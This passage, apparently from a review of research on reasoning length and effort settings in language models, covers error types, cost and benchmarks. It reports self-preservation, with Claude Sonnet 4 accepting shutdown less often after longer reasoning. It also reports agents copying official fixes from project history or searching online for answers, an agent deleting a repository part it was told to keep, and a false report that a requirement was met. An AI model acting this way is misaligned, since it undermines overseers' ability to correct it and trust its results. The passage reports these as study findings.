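| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning failure | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Misread problem | 15.0% | 30.4% |
| Context confusion | 1.9% | 29.2% |
| Hallucination | 8.7% | 12.4% |
| Syntax error | 4.4% | 9.4% |
| Program cut short | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Total | 43.0% | 84.1% |

The paper calls these figures a distribution of failure modes but doesn't state what they are shares of. They are more likely shares of the failed answers than of all sub-problems. If they were shares of all sub-problems, the failures and right answers with thinking on would add up to 112%, which is possible only if one answer can count as several failures. If they are shares of the failed answers, more than half of the failures with thinking off have no category, compared with about one in six with thinking on.

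On this reading, misread problems rose in number as well as in proportion, from about 11 to 22 per 100 sub-problems, since the total number of failures hardly changed. But part of the rise may be due only to more of the failures having a label. Among labelled failures, the share of misread problems barely changed, from 35% to 36%, while reasoning failures fell from 27% to 1% and context confusion rose from 4% to 35%. These last two changes are much more trustworthy than the doubling of misread problems.

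Context confusion means that text from the prompt or the reasoning ends up in the program. In one example, the thinking model put a line of background on measuring vegetation from satellite images into its code without marking it as a comment, so the code could not compile. The paper's example of a misread problem is less convincing because the printed code doesn't match the explanation. The code stores an image's height as a signed number, but Zeng and colleagues say the model made it unsigned when it needed to allow negative values.

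The two overall scores also understate the difference thinking made, because they give four programming languages equal weight. With thinking, the model fell from 46.4% to 15.7% on MATLAB but rose from 0% to 33.3% on Stata, which has only 3 of the 125 main problems. Doubao-1.6 was the weakest model tested, and a stronger one might not mix up its notes and its code.

### What answers without thinking get wrong

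In *Counting on Thinking* (September 2026), Xue, Wilson and Xiong gave seven small models a simple task. The models saw a sequence of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and had to decide which of two letters had appeared more often. The basic version had 40 letters, split roughly 22 to 18. Each model answered from the same point in the conversation, once directly and once after thinking.

A running difference solves the task:

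$$z_i = z_{i-1} + x_i$$

Here x_i is +1 if letter i is the first target, −1 if it is the second, and 0 if it is neither. The sign of the final total gives the answer, so every letter should count equally, wherever it appears. To see how much each position really counted, Xue and colleagues fitted the equation

$$y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \varepsilon$$

where y is how strongly the model favoured the first target over the second, and w_i is the weight of the letter at position i. A model that counts properly has equal weights.

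In the direct answers, the first letter counted a little, most of the sequence counted for almost nothing, and the last few letters counted a lot. If a sequence has 22 As and 18 Bs but ends in a run of Bs, a model answering directly will tend to answer B. On average, the direct answers were about as accurate as guessing.

With thinking on, the weights were nearly equal. In the reasoning that Xue and colleagues examined, the models went through the letters again and wrote down counts, and the final answer drew on those counts. The researchers inspected only selected examples and didn't test how changing a written count affects the answer. But their attention measurements support this explanation. Even after thinking, the models' attention to the original letters when answering was still concentrated on the first and last ones, so the improvement didn't come from attending to the letters more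 evenly.

Feedback did not make up for the lack of thinking. When the models played ten games in one conversation without thinking, and were told after each decision only whether it was right, their answers became more confident and worse.

All seven models use at most 12 billion parameters per token, and a larger model might count better without thinking. The one-letter-per-turn format is also unusual. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used a more ordinary format, scattering up to 20 items through a text of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, and compared 12 groups of models with and without thinking. Without thinking, accuracy fell sharply as the number of items grew, even in short texts.

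Thinking did much better but still got worse in long texts, where the model has to find each item in turn and may miss one. If it misses any given item with probability γ, the chance of a correct count of N items is about

$$(1-\gamma)^N$$

If a model has a 2% chance of missing each item, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of counting 5 items correctly and a 67% chance of counting 20 correctly. Thinking therefore doesn't eliminate counting errors in long texts, though the remaining errors probably come from missing items rather than adding them up wrong.

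Models answering without thinking also struggle when sources disagree. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave DeepSeek-V3.2 questions with 20 documents, placing the only one that contained the answer in five different positions. In October 2026, they analyzed the 65 questions on which the model did better with thinking enabled, to see what had gone wrong when it was disabled. In 25 cases, the model had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. In 18, it cited documents but left out the most relevant one. The other 22 had no visible explanation.

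This breakdown covers only questions on which thinking helped, so it can't show how often conflicting documents also mislead a model that thinks, or what new mistakes thinking introduced.

The order of the answer options can also affect accuracy. Li and colleagues placed the right answer to each multiple-choice question at A, B, C and D in turn. Qwen3-235B's accuracy varied by 12.1 points depending on the letter when it answered directly, but by only 2.7 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied by just 1.6 points when it answered directly and by 3.4 with step-by-step reasoning, so written reasoning doesn't always make a model less sensitive to order.

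### What long reasoning gets wrong

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (July 2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which models do worse the longer they think. There were four families:

- Counting two objects in a prompt that also contains irrelevant mathematics or program code.
- Predicting a student's grade from facts about the student's life, some of which have little to do with grades.
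- Solving logic-grid puzzles, in which many clues together determine who has what.
- Answering multiple-choice questions about AI risk, such as whether the model minds being switched off.

The experimenters compared reasoning of different lengths in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for different amounts of thinking, including none. In the natural version, they sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. The natural version is weaker evidence because they didn't set the lengths.

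One counting question mentions an apple and an orange, adds a riddle giving a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer to every question in this family is two. With little or no reasoning, all the models were almost always right, but Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In the reasoning that led to such errors, the models considered the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers and tried to use them.

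DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell much more, from 70% to 30% with five distracting sentences, but only in the natural version, where the experimenters did not request a particular length. R1's confusion may therefore have caused the long attempts, rather than the other way round.

Gema and colleagues list five failure modes in all.

| Failure mode | Models that showed it |
| --- | --- |
| Distraction by irrelevant details | Claude models, especially Opus 4 |
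| Using a memorised solution because the problem looks familiar | OpenAI's o-series, especially o3 |
| Moving from sensible assumptions to misleading features | Most consistently Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini |
| Losing focus in long deductions | All models, mainly in the natural version |
| Stronger expressions of self-preservation | Claude Sonnet 4 |

The second failure mode appeared in trivial questions worded to resemble famous paradoxes. One mentions a room in which two people probably share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are, to which the answer is one. o3 did better on these questions when the experimenters added more distracting sentences, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 also tried to solve the paradox, so the mistake was not limited to OpenAI's models.

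In the grades task, Gema and colleagues measured which factors the model relied on. Hours of study were the best predictor of the real grades, with a correlation of 0.73. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions correlated at 0.43 with hours of study. At the largest thinking budget, this fell to 0.22, and the model gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it 16 students with their grades kept the correlation at 0.84 or higher at every budget. Examples don't always help, though. In the palindrome test by Larni and colleagues, thinking lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy only when the prompt included examples.

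The evidence on logic puzzles is weaker than the table's "all models" suggests. In the natural version, longer attempts were less accurate, and the longest tried every possible arrangement and doubted sound deductions. (Agents can similarly waste effort by repeatedly checking finished work.) In the controlled version, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell, then recovered, and o3's results were too noisy to show a trend.

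The last failure mode concerns whether models accept being switched off, a question with no correct answer, so it is not a mistake in the usual sense. With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Trends on the other AI-risk questions were mostly weak or noisy.

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to produce these failures, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. The same models stayed accurate when they reasoned for longer on ordinary arithmetic sets, even on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to school problems. Newer models have since replaced all nine models in the study.

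*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) later found the first failure mode in other models. The study added three kinds of distraction to 11 existing tests: random documents, unrelated chats, and passages that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. With these in the prompt, accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. The distractions also lowered accuracy a lot overall. On one test that requires combining several documents, the lookalike passages cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0% to 33.0%. Thinking can't account for that whole drop, because the model was also thinking when it scored 84.0%.

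Training can reduce the problem. With lookalike passages in the prompt, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 across the tests. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised the average to 31.5, and an extra reward for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4. Newer models may therefore be harder to distract, but Lee and colleagues tested models from 2025, so their results can't confirm this.

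### Very long wrong answers about beliefs

HiToM is a set of questions about nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben believes the ball is, with up to four levels of nesting. In February 2026, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reported that o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its right answers were much shorter. The paper concludes that long deliberation itself causes wrong answers, by adding noise and overwriting good first impressions.

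A simpler explanation for at least part of this is that many of the very long wrong answers may have been cut off by a token limit, as happened in several experiments with such limits. The experimenters limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it. At four to five characters per token, that is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters, the same range where R1's errors are concentrated.

The results for Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. It scored 48.1% on HiToM with thinking on and 55.8% with it off. When the experimenters stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%. But stopping early would also help if long deliberation were the whole problem, so this result can't distinguish the two explanations. Repeating the test with a much larger output limit would tell them apart.

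The paper also found that thinking models did better without answer options. Removing them raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and Qwen3-8B's with thinking on from 48.1% to 62.9%, but lowered Qwen3-8B's with thinking off from 55.7% to 51.0%. In the paper's example, the model given options looks for reasons to pick one or another instead of working through the story in order. This would be a real difference in how the two modes fail, but comparing a long list of options also uses up tokens, so the output limit may also have contributed.

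The two modes failed on different questions. On the most deeply nested ones, Qwen3-32B got 107 right with thinking on and 97 with it off, but only 58 were right in both modes. Judging by the totals alone, thinking would seem to have changed very little, though some of the mismatch may be due to chance.

### Taking "some" and "or" literally

Thinking can also change how a model interprets a sentence. People usually take "Some boys play" to mean that not all the boys do, although the sentence would still be true if they all did. Likewise, people usually take "or" to exclude "both". In October 2026, *Entertain, then Cancel* asked models which reading the speaker intended, varying only how much the models thought.

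On 300 sentences with "some", Qwen3-8B chose the "not all" reading 38.8% of the time with thinking off and 1.1% with it on. Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models tested read "some" or "or" more literally. GPT-5 also became more literal between its lowest and highest effort settings, by 20.6 points for "some" and 18.8 for "or".

To find where the reading changed, the experimenters cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at different points and made it answer. The share of answers using the everyday "not all" reading rose from 35.8% with no reasoning to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to almost zero by the end of the reasoning. In about two-thirds of the runs, the model would have given the everyday reading if stopped at some early point, but it finished with the literal one.

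The effect is not universal. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and V4-Flash read "some" less literally, by 8.9 and 16.9 points respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also read it less literally when it had to answer yes or no, but slightly more literally when it had three options.

Thinking does not make models worse at implied meaning in general. When someone answers "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", the listener has to infer that this means no. On one set of such indirect answers, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points. The shift toward literal readings seems limited mainly to words that also have a strict meaning in logic, which a reasoning model can check against a rule.

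The literal reading is correct in a logic exam but can be a mistake elsewhere. If a colleague reports that some of the tests failed, an assistant that leaves open whether all of them failed has misunderstood the message, even though its logic is sound.

Two other studies provide similar evidence. According to *Entertain, then Cancel*, an earlier study, ImplicatureX, also found that Qwen3 recognises fewer such implications in thinking mode. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) gives an example in which the thinking version of Qwen3-30B accepted a formally derived conclusion that doesn't match everyday reasoning. The second study is weaker support because it compares the thinking version with a separately trained model that doesn't think.

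### Mistakes by depth

The table lists these mistakes with those from the earlier experiments on skipped, stopped and prolonged reasoning. Rows marked "one study" could easily change with the next experiment.

| Depth | Typical mistake | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No thinking | Small slips in arithmetic when the answer has to come at once | Several studies |
| No thinking | The last items in a sequence count too much | **One study**, seven small models |
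| No thinking | Conflicts between documents go unnoticed | **One study**, 25 questions |
| No thinking | Faulty logic in programs | **One study**, one model |
| Shallow thinking | A wrong first answer goes unchecked | **One study**, with irrelevant text in the prompt |
| Thinking stopped at a limit | No answer, or a guess from unfinished work | Several studies |
| Full thinking | Missed items when counting in long texts | **One study**, 12 groups of models |
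| Full thinking | Background text ends up in the program | **One study**, one model |
| Long thinking | A right answer changes to a wrong one | Several studies |
| Long thinking | Irrelevant details affect the answer | Two studies, models from 2025 |
| Long thinking | A memorised solution replaces the question asked | **One study**, models from 2025 |
| Long thinking | Misleading features replace sensible assumptions | **One study**, models from 2025 |
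| Long thinking | Very long wrong answers about nested beliefs | **One study**, possibly due to its output limit |
| Long thinking | Literal readings of "some" and "or" | Two studies, with exceptions among newer models |

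## Effort settings in current models and agents

Most of the experiments described so far cut or extended the reasoning directly. Users of current commercial models usually can't do this, but they can choose an effort setting. When a model acts as an agent, working through a task over many calls and using tools such as a terminal, the setting also affects how many actions it takes.

### How developers train effort levels

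*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists the training methods that developers have disclosed for effort settings. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget for the problem. Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling an effort value during reinforcement learning and penalised every token.

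*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes one such method in detail. The system prompt contains an effort number b between 1 and 100. For each training problem, the model writes several answers at each of a few effort levels, and long reasoning reduces the reward:

$$r_{\text{length}} = -\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, and C_max is the largest possible penalty. The rate k(b) falls as the effort number rises, and τ sets how quickly. If τ were 25, the penalty per token at effort 100 would be e⁻², or about 14%, of the penalty at effort 50.

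The developers justify the exponential with a simplified model of a single problem. Thinking pays until one more token raises the chance of a right answer by less than it costs. Suppose the benefit of another token fades exponentially, falling to 37% of its value every s tokens. Then moving from effort b₁ to b₂ lengthens the best amount of reasoning by

$$\frac{s}{\tau}\,(b_2 - b_1)$$

If τ is 25, raising effort from 50 to 75 would add 200 tokens on an easy problem where s is 200, and 5,000 tokens on a hard one where s is 5,000. The developers call this a local approximation, but the measured lengths roughly fit it. Between effort 25 and effort 100, the average answer grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on AIME 2026, and from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens on MathArena Apex, a set of much harder competition problems.

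This training does not guarantee that a higher effort level gives better results on every task. The method compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem at the same level, so a high-effort answer is not rewarded for beating a low-effort one or penalized for doing worse. Training also optimizes average reward, which can rise while results on some problems get worse. Sun and colleagues make the same point about the disclosed methods in general.

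### Steady averages in DeepSeek's models

The earlier DeepSeek-V4 models have three modes, called Non-think, High and Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for these modes, with different length penalties and context windows, and then distilled the specialists into one model. In Max mode, the model also receives an instruction to be as thorough as it can. The table gives scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models.

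| Test | Non-think | High | Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| MathArena Apex | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (terminal tasks) | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
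| MCPAtlas (tool use) | 69.4% | 74.2% | 73.6% |

Turning thinking on made a very large difference in mathematics and a much smaller one in agent tasks. This may be because an agent can work in small steps and see the result of each one, even with thinking off. The mathematics gap may also be partly due to context limits, since the Non-think runs had a window of only 8,000 tokens on the reasoning tests, compared with 128,000 for High and 384,000 for Max.

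In DeepSeek's tests of both V4 models, going from High to Max effort usually added a few points or less. Max scored lower than High only twice, by 0.6 and 0.2 points.

V4.1-Flash replaced the separate modes with the continuous scale. Raising its effort from 25 to 100 improved its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and its scores on two agent benchmarks by about eight points, while using roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. The gains on the reasoning tests were uneven. Apex rose by 40.3 points, which accounts for more than half of the improvement in the average, while GPQA Diamond rose by only 1.3.

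According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, effort between 60 and 80 achieves most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens, and the final step to 100 makes agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for marginal gains. Accuracy also rises less smoothly with effort than the averages indicate. When DeepSeek ran the model in three scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools, accuracy improved overall but had plateaus and dips at intermediate levels in most of the tests.

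*The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports the same flattening across several model families. GPT-5.5 gained 0.3 points on GPQA Diamond when it moved from high effort to xhigh, the next level up, and some similar increases in effort lowered accuracy.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers

Anthropic describes effort as a signal, not a token budget. It says most of Claude Fable 5.2's gain in capability comes at high effort or below. Above that level, gains depend on the task, and max costs more than xhigh, "often for only a small gain". Anthropic advises developers to test several levels on their own tasks.

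The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking in different models. The amount at each level differs between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, while earlier Opus models defaulted to high, so a developer who switches from an earlier Opus model to Opus 5.5 and leaves the setting blank gets a lower level.

Developers can no longer turn thinking off in some of the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects requests to turn it off at every effort level, and thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Haiku 5.5 still lets developers turn it off at high effort or below. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the effort level "none", while GPT-5.5 accepts it. Researchers therefore can't exactly repeat experiments that compare thinking on with thinking off when they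 use the public services for models that don't allow this. The nearest substitute is low effort, at which Claude Sonnet 5 almost never used thinking on short moral questions.

### Eight models at every level

In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published the broadest comparison of effort levels so far. They tested three sizes of GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna, from largest to smallest), Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2026 and GPQA Diamond, need only one model call per question. The other two test agents on 89 computer terminal tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, which involve repairing or extending real software.

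The tasks, prompts and agent software stayed the same, and only the effort setting changed. The GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5 were tested only up to xhigh because max would have cost too much.

More effort usually raised average scores. On AIME, seven of the eight models scored 3 to 25 points higher at their highest level than at their lowest thinking level, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored one point lower.

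### Tasks gained and lost

Models often failed tasks at a higher effort level that they had solved at a lower one. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. All eight models lost at least one Terminal-Bench task between their lowest and highest levels.

A rising total can hide these losses. At medium effort, Inkling solved 21 GPQA questions that it had failed at low effort, but failed 5 that it had solved at low effort, for a net gain of 16. It failed each of those five on all four attempts.

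The biggest limitation of these results is that each agent task ran only once per effort level. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 89 tasks at either of two levels. The chance that it solves a task at the lower level and fails it at the higher one is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. Even though effort had no effect, the model would seem to lose about eight tasks at the higher level and gain about eight others.

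To check this, Sun and colleagues used DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with published results for five of their models. Each model had four runs per task at almost every effort level. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs succeeded, and as lost if the model solved it at the lower level but failed all four runs at the higher one. Every model still lost tasks at every step between levels. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and xhigh.

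Four runs aren't enough to rule out chance either. If a model solves a task 30% of the time at both levels, the task still has an 18% chance of counting as lost. The researchers say the reversals occurred at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made the model less likely to solve any particular task. When a user runs a task once, high effort can still fail where low effort would have succeeded, but a second run at the same level could also have failed.

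Limits on the runs may also have caused some of the losses. Terminal-Bench stops an agent when its time is up, and a correct SWE-Bench Pro solution counted as a failure if it cost more than $5. High-effort runs are more likely to exceed these limits because they take longer and cost more.

### The price of effort on solved tasks

The evidence on cost is stronger. Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every effort level, so that harder tasks couldn't drive up the cost of high effort. The average cost still rose with effort, in the most extreme case to 42 times the cost at the lowest level. More typically, raising effort from low to xhigh on Terminal-Bench multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

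For agents, much of the extra cost comes from reading. Every call sends the model the whole history of the task so far, and the history grows with each call. If each call adds a tokens, then n calls process

$$a(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{a\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens of input, so doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the input. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh, which is 1.9 times as many. Its charges for input rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task, or 3.5 times. The total went from $0.27 to $1.24.

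The repeated DeepSWE runs are much stronger evidence for this finding than for the lost tasks. Among tasks solved at every effort level, average cost rose with each step in effort for all five models. From low to xhigh, it rose by a factor of 4.2 for GPT-5.6-sol and 5.2 for Claude Sonnet 5. Input made up 69% to 91% of the cost.

At least some of this extra spending probably bought reliability. GPT-5.6-luna's accuracy on single AIME attempts was 75.7% at low effort and 96.7% at xhigh. Counting solved problems can hide such gains, because an AIME problem counted as solved at a given effort level if at least one attempt in ten was right. A problem that a model solved once in ten tries at low effort and every time at xhigh would still be in the group where effort supposedly made no difference.

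The bill also leaves out the time that users spend waiting. Sun and colleagues estimated the full cost as

$$C_{\text{full}} = C_{\text{API}} + \frac{w\,N}{3600\,r}$$

where C_API is the provider's charge, N is the number of tokens the model writes, r is its speed in tokens per second, and w is an hourly wage. They used the US average of $33.54. At 60 tokens per second, 20,000 tokens take about five and a half minutes, which adds $3.11. With waiting included, the average xhigh run of GPT-5.6-sol on the solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks cost $4.62 instead of $1.24. This assumes that the user does nothing else in the meantime, so it is closer to an upper estimate for anyone who leaves an agent running in the background.

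### Agents with thinking off

Switching thinking off can raise or lower the cost of a task. On one set of tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls per task with thinking off and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs with thinking off cost 4.6 times as much. They saved the thinking tokens but spent far more on rereading a longer history. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, however, GPT-5.6-sol needed 15 calls and $0.19 with thinking off, compared with 27 calls and $1.00 at xhigh, and solved the task both times.

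Models sometimes scored higher with thinking off than at low effort. Inkling solved 42.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks with thinking off, 31.5% at low effort and 37.1% at max effort. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on AIME with thinking off and 72.3% at low effort.

Anthropic's effort setting probably explains the Claude result. The setting applies to all the text a model writes, including its reply, and Claude Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort. Sun and colleagues describe setting an effort level only for the runs with thinking on. The runs without thinking would then have used high effort with an empty thinking block, leaving the model free to work at length in its reply, much like the leakage in hybrid models. If so, this comparison was between long replies and short thinking, and it provides little evidence about whether a small amount of thinking does harm.

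### What agents do with more effort

Effort settings can also change how an agent finds a solution. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks include each software project's history, which can contain the developers' own fix for the problem. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of the tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh effort.

In one case, a model at xhigh effort wrote its own fix, then searched the history, found the official fix, and replaced its own with an exact copy. With thinking off, the same model solved the task from the description and the code, and both runs counted as successes.

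Sun and colleagues therefore built a corrected version of the benchmark that removes the project history and blocks most internet access. GPT-5.6-sol still tried to find answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh, but the attempts no longer worked. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at its lowest and highest thinking levels.

| Model | Original, lowest → highest | Corrected, lowest → highest |
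| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |

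On the original benchmark, the highest effort level beat the lowest by an average of 26 points. On the corrected one, the average gain was 8 points, and GPT-5.6-sol's gain disappeared. About two-thirds of the apparent benefit of effort depended on material that the corrected version removed. Not all of that difference is copying, because the material included project history, which programmers often read to understand code. With 44 tasks and one run each, the figures for individual models are rough. But at its highest effort level, every model scored 11 to 30 points lower on the corrected version.

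Higher effort also brought more checking. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in a sample of runs. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

This comparison leaves out tasks that failed at low effort and passed at high effort. Any task that passed because of the extra checks would be in that group, so these figures don't show that the checks were useless.

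Checks can still miss important errors, though. In a Terminal-Bench task about inserting DNA, GPT-5.6-sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the result failed the benchmark's test for that requirement. The low-effort run passed. In another task, which involved cleaning up a software repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at max effort than at its lower level, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a part that it was supposed to preserve.

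### Running out of steps

More effort can badly hurt an agent's performance when it has a fixed number of steps. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 600 computer tasks in which other agents give false or outdated reports. In a typical task, another agent reports that some software is working when a dashboard shows it failing. The model has to notice the conflict, find out the truth from screenshots and files, and fix the problem, usually within 20 steps.

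Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 13.5% of the tasks at low effort, 3.2% at medium and 3.0% at high. It ran out of steps on 89.2% of the tasks, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 5. About 90% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's tokens were reasoning.

Lai and colleagues blame loops of thinking that crowded out useful actions in one part of the paper and repeated tool calls in another. Repeated calls better explain why the model reached the step limit, because a long thought uses tokens but doesn't use up a step unless it leads to another action. Either way, the model used all 20 steps without finishing the job. A token limit does similar damage, but here the agent runs out of actions rather than tokens.

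The collapse was an exception. Lai and colleagues ran ten models at low, medium and high effort. From low to high effort, seven improved by between 0.3 and 7.0 percentage points, one did not change, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell by 0.2 points. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, rising from 13.8% to 20.8%.

A larger step limit can also raise scores substantially. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 12.8% of the tasks with a limit of 20 steps and 29.2% with 40, so its score at 20 steps understated what it can do.

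### Starting low and trying again

The best effort level differs between tasks, so it would help to know in advance which tasks need more effort. Sun and colleagues had models read each task description and choose their own level, but this did not consistently beat choosing at random. The router that Aggarwal and colleagues tried had similar trouble telling easy questions from hard ones.

A simpler policy works better. The model first tries the task at its lowest thinking level, and a program checks the result. If the check fails, the model starts over at its highest level. Sun and colleagues call this "naïve laddering" and calculated its results from their existing runs.

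Whether it saves money depends on how often the cheap attempt succeeds. Let p be the share of tasks that the model solves at the low level, c the average cost of a low-effort attempt, and h the average cost of high effort on the tasks that low effort can solve. Compared with always using high effort, the average saving per task is

$$ph - c$$

The policy avoids paying h on a share p of the tasks but pays c on all of them. If low effort costs $0.30 per task and solves 75% of the tasks, and a high-effort run would have cost $0.90, the policy saves 0.75 × $0.90 − $0.30, or about $0.38 per task.

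Compared with always using the highest level, the median saving across the eight models was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, the policy raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. It raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%. But the policy increased the cost of Terminal-Bench for four of the eight models, including an 88.3% increase for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

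The policy matched or beat the highest effort level's success rate for every model on every benchmark. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the policy gets two attempts and succeeds if either does, so it can't do worse than the single high-effort run it is compared with.

Sun and colleagues used the repeated DeepSWE runs for a fairer test that allowed every policy up to two attempts. Each cell gives the share of tasks solved, with the average cost per task in brackets.

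| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8% ($0.03) | 57.1% ($0.31) | 70.6% ($0.43) |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7% ($0.61) | 64.6% ($1.69) | 72.0% ($2.38) |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6% ($1.69) | 76.8% ($3.80) | 79.9% ($6.04) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% ($3.81) | 59.0% ($10.99) | 64.2% ($17.61) |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% ($4.78) | 57.5% ($5.50) | 61.5% ($6.14) |

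For GLM-5.2, "low" refers to the "high" effort setting, its lowest thinking level. Two attempts at the highest level solved the most tasks for every model but also cost the most. Making the first attempt at low effort instead lowered GPT-5.6-sol's score by 3 points and its cost by more than a third, which many users would accept. For GPT-5.6-luna, the same change lowered the score by 13.5 points and saved 12 cents per task. Luna almost never solves these tasks at low effort, so the first attempt is nearly always wasted.

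These figures assume a check that is never wrong. Software often comes with tests that are nearly this reliable, and Lean can check formal proofs, but most questions have no comparable check. If low effort solves 60% of the tasks and the check wrongly accepts a fifth of the failures, then 8% of all tasks end with a wrong result and no second attempt. Letting the model judge its own work is a risky substitute, since GPT-5.6-sol's report on the DNA task would have passed such a check.
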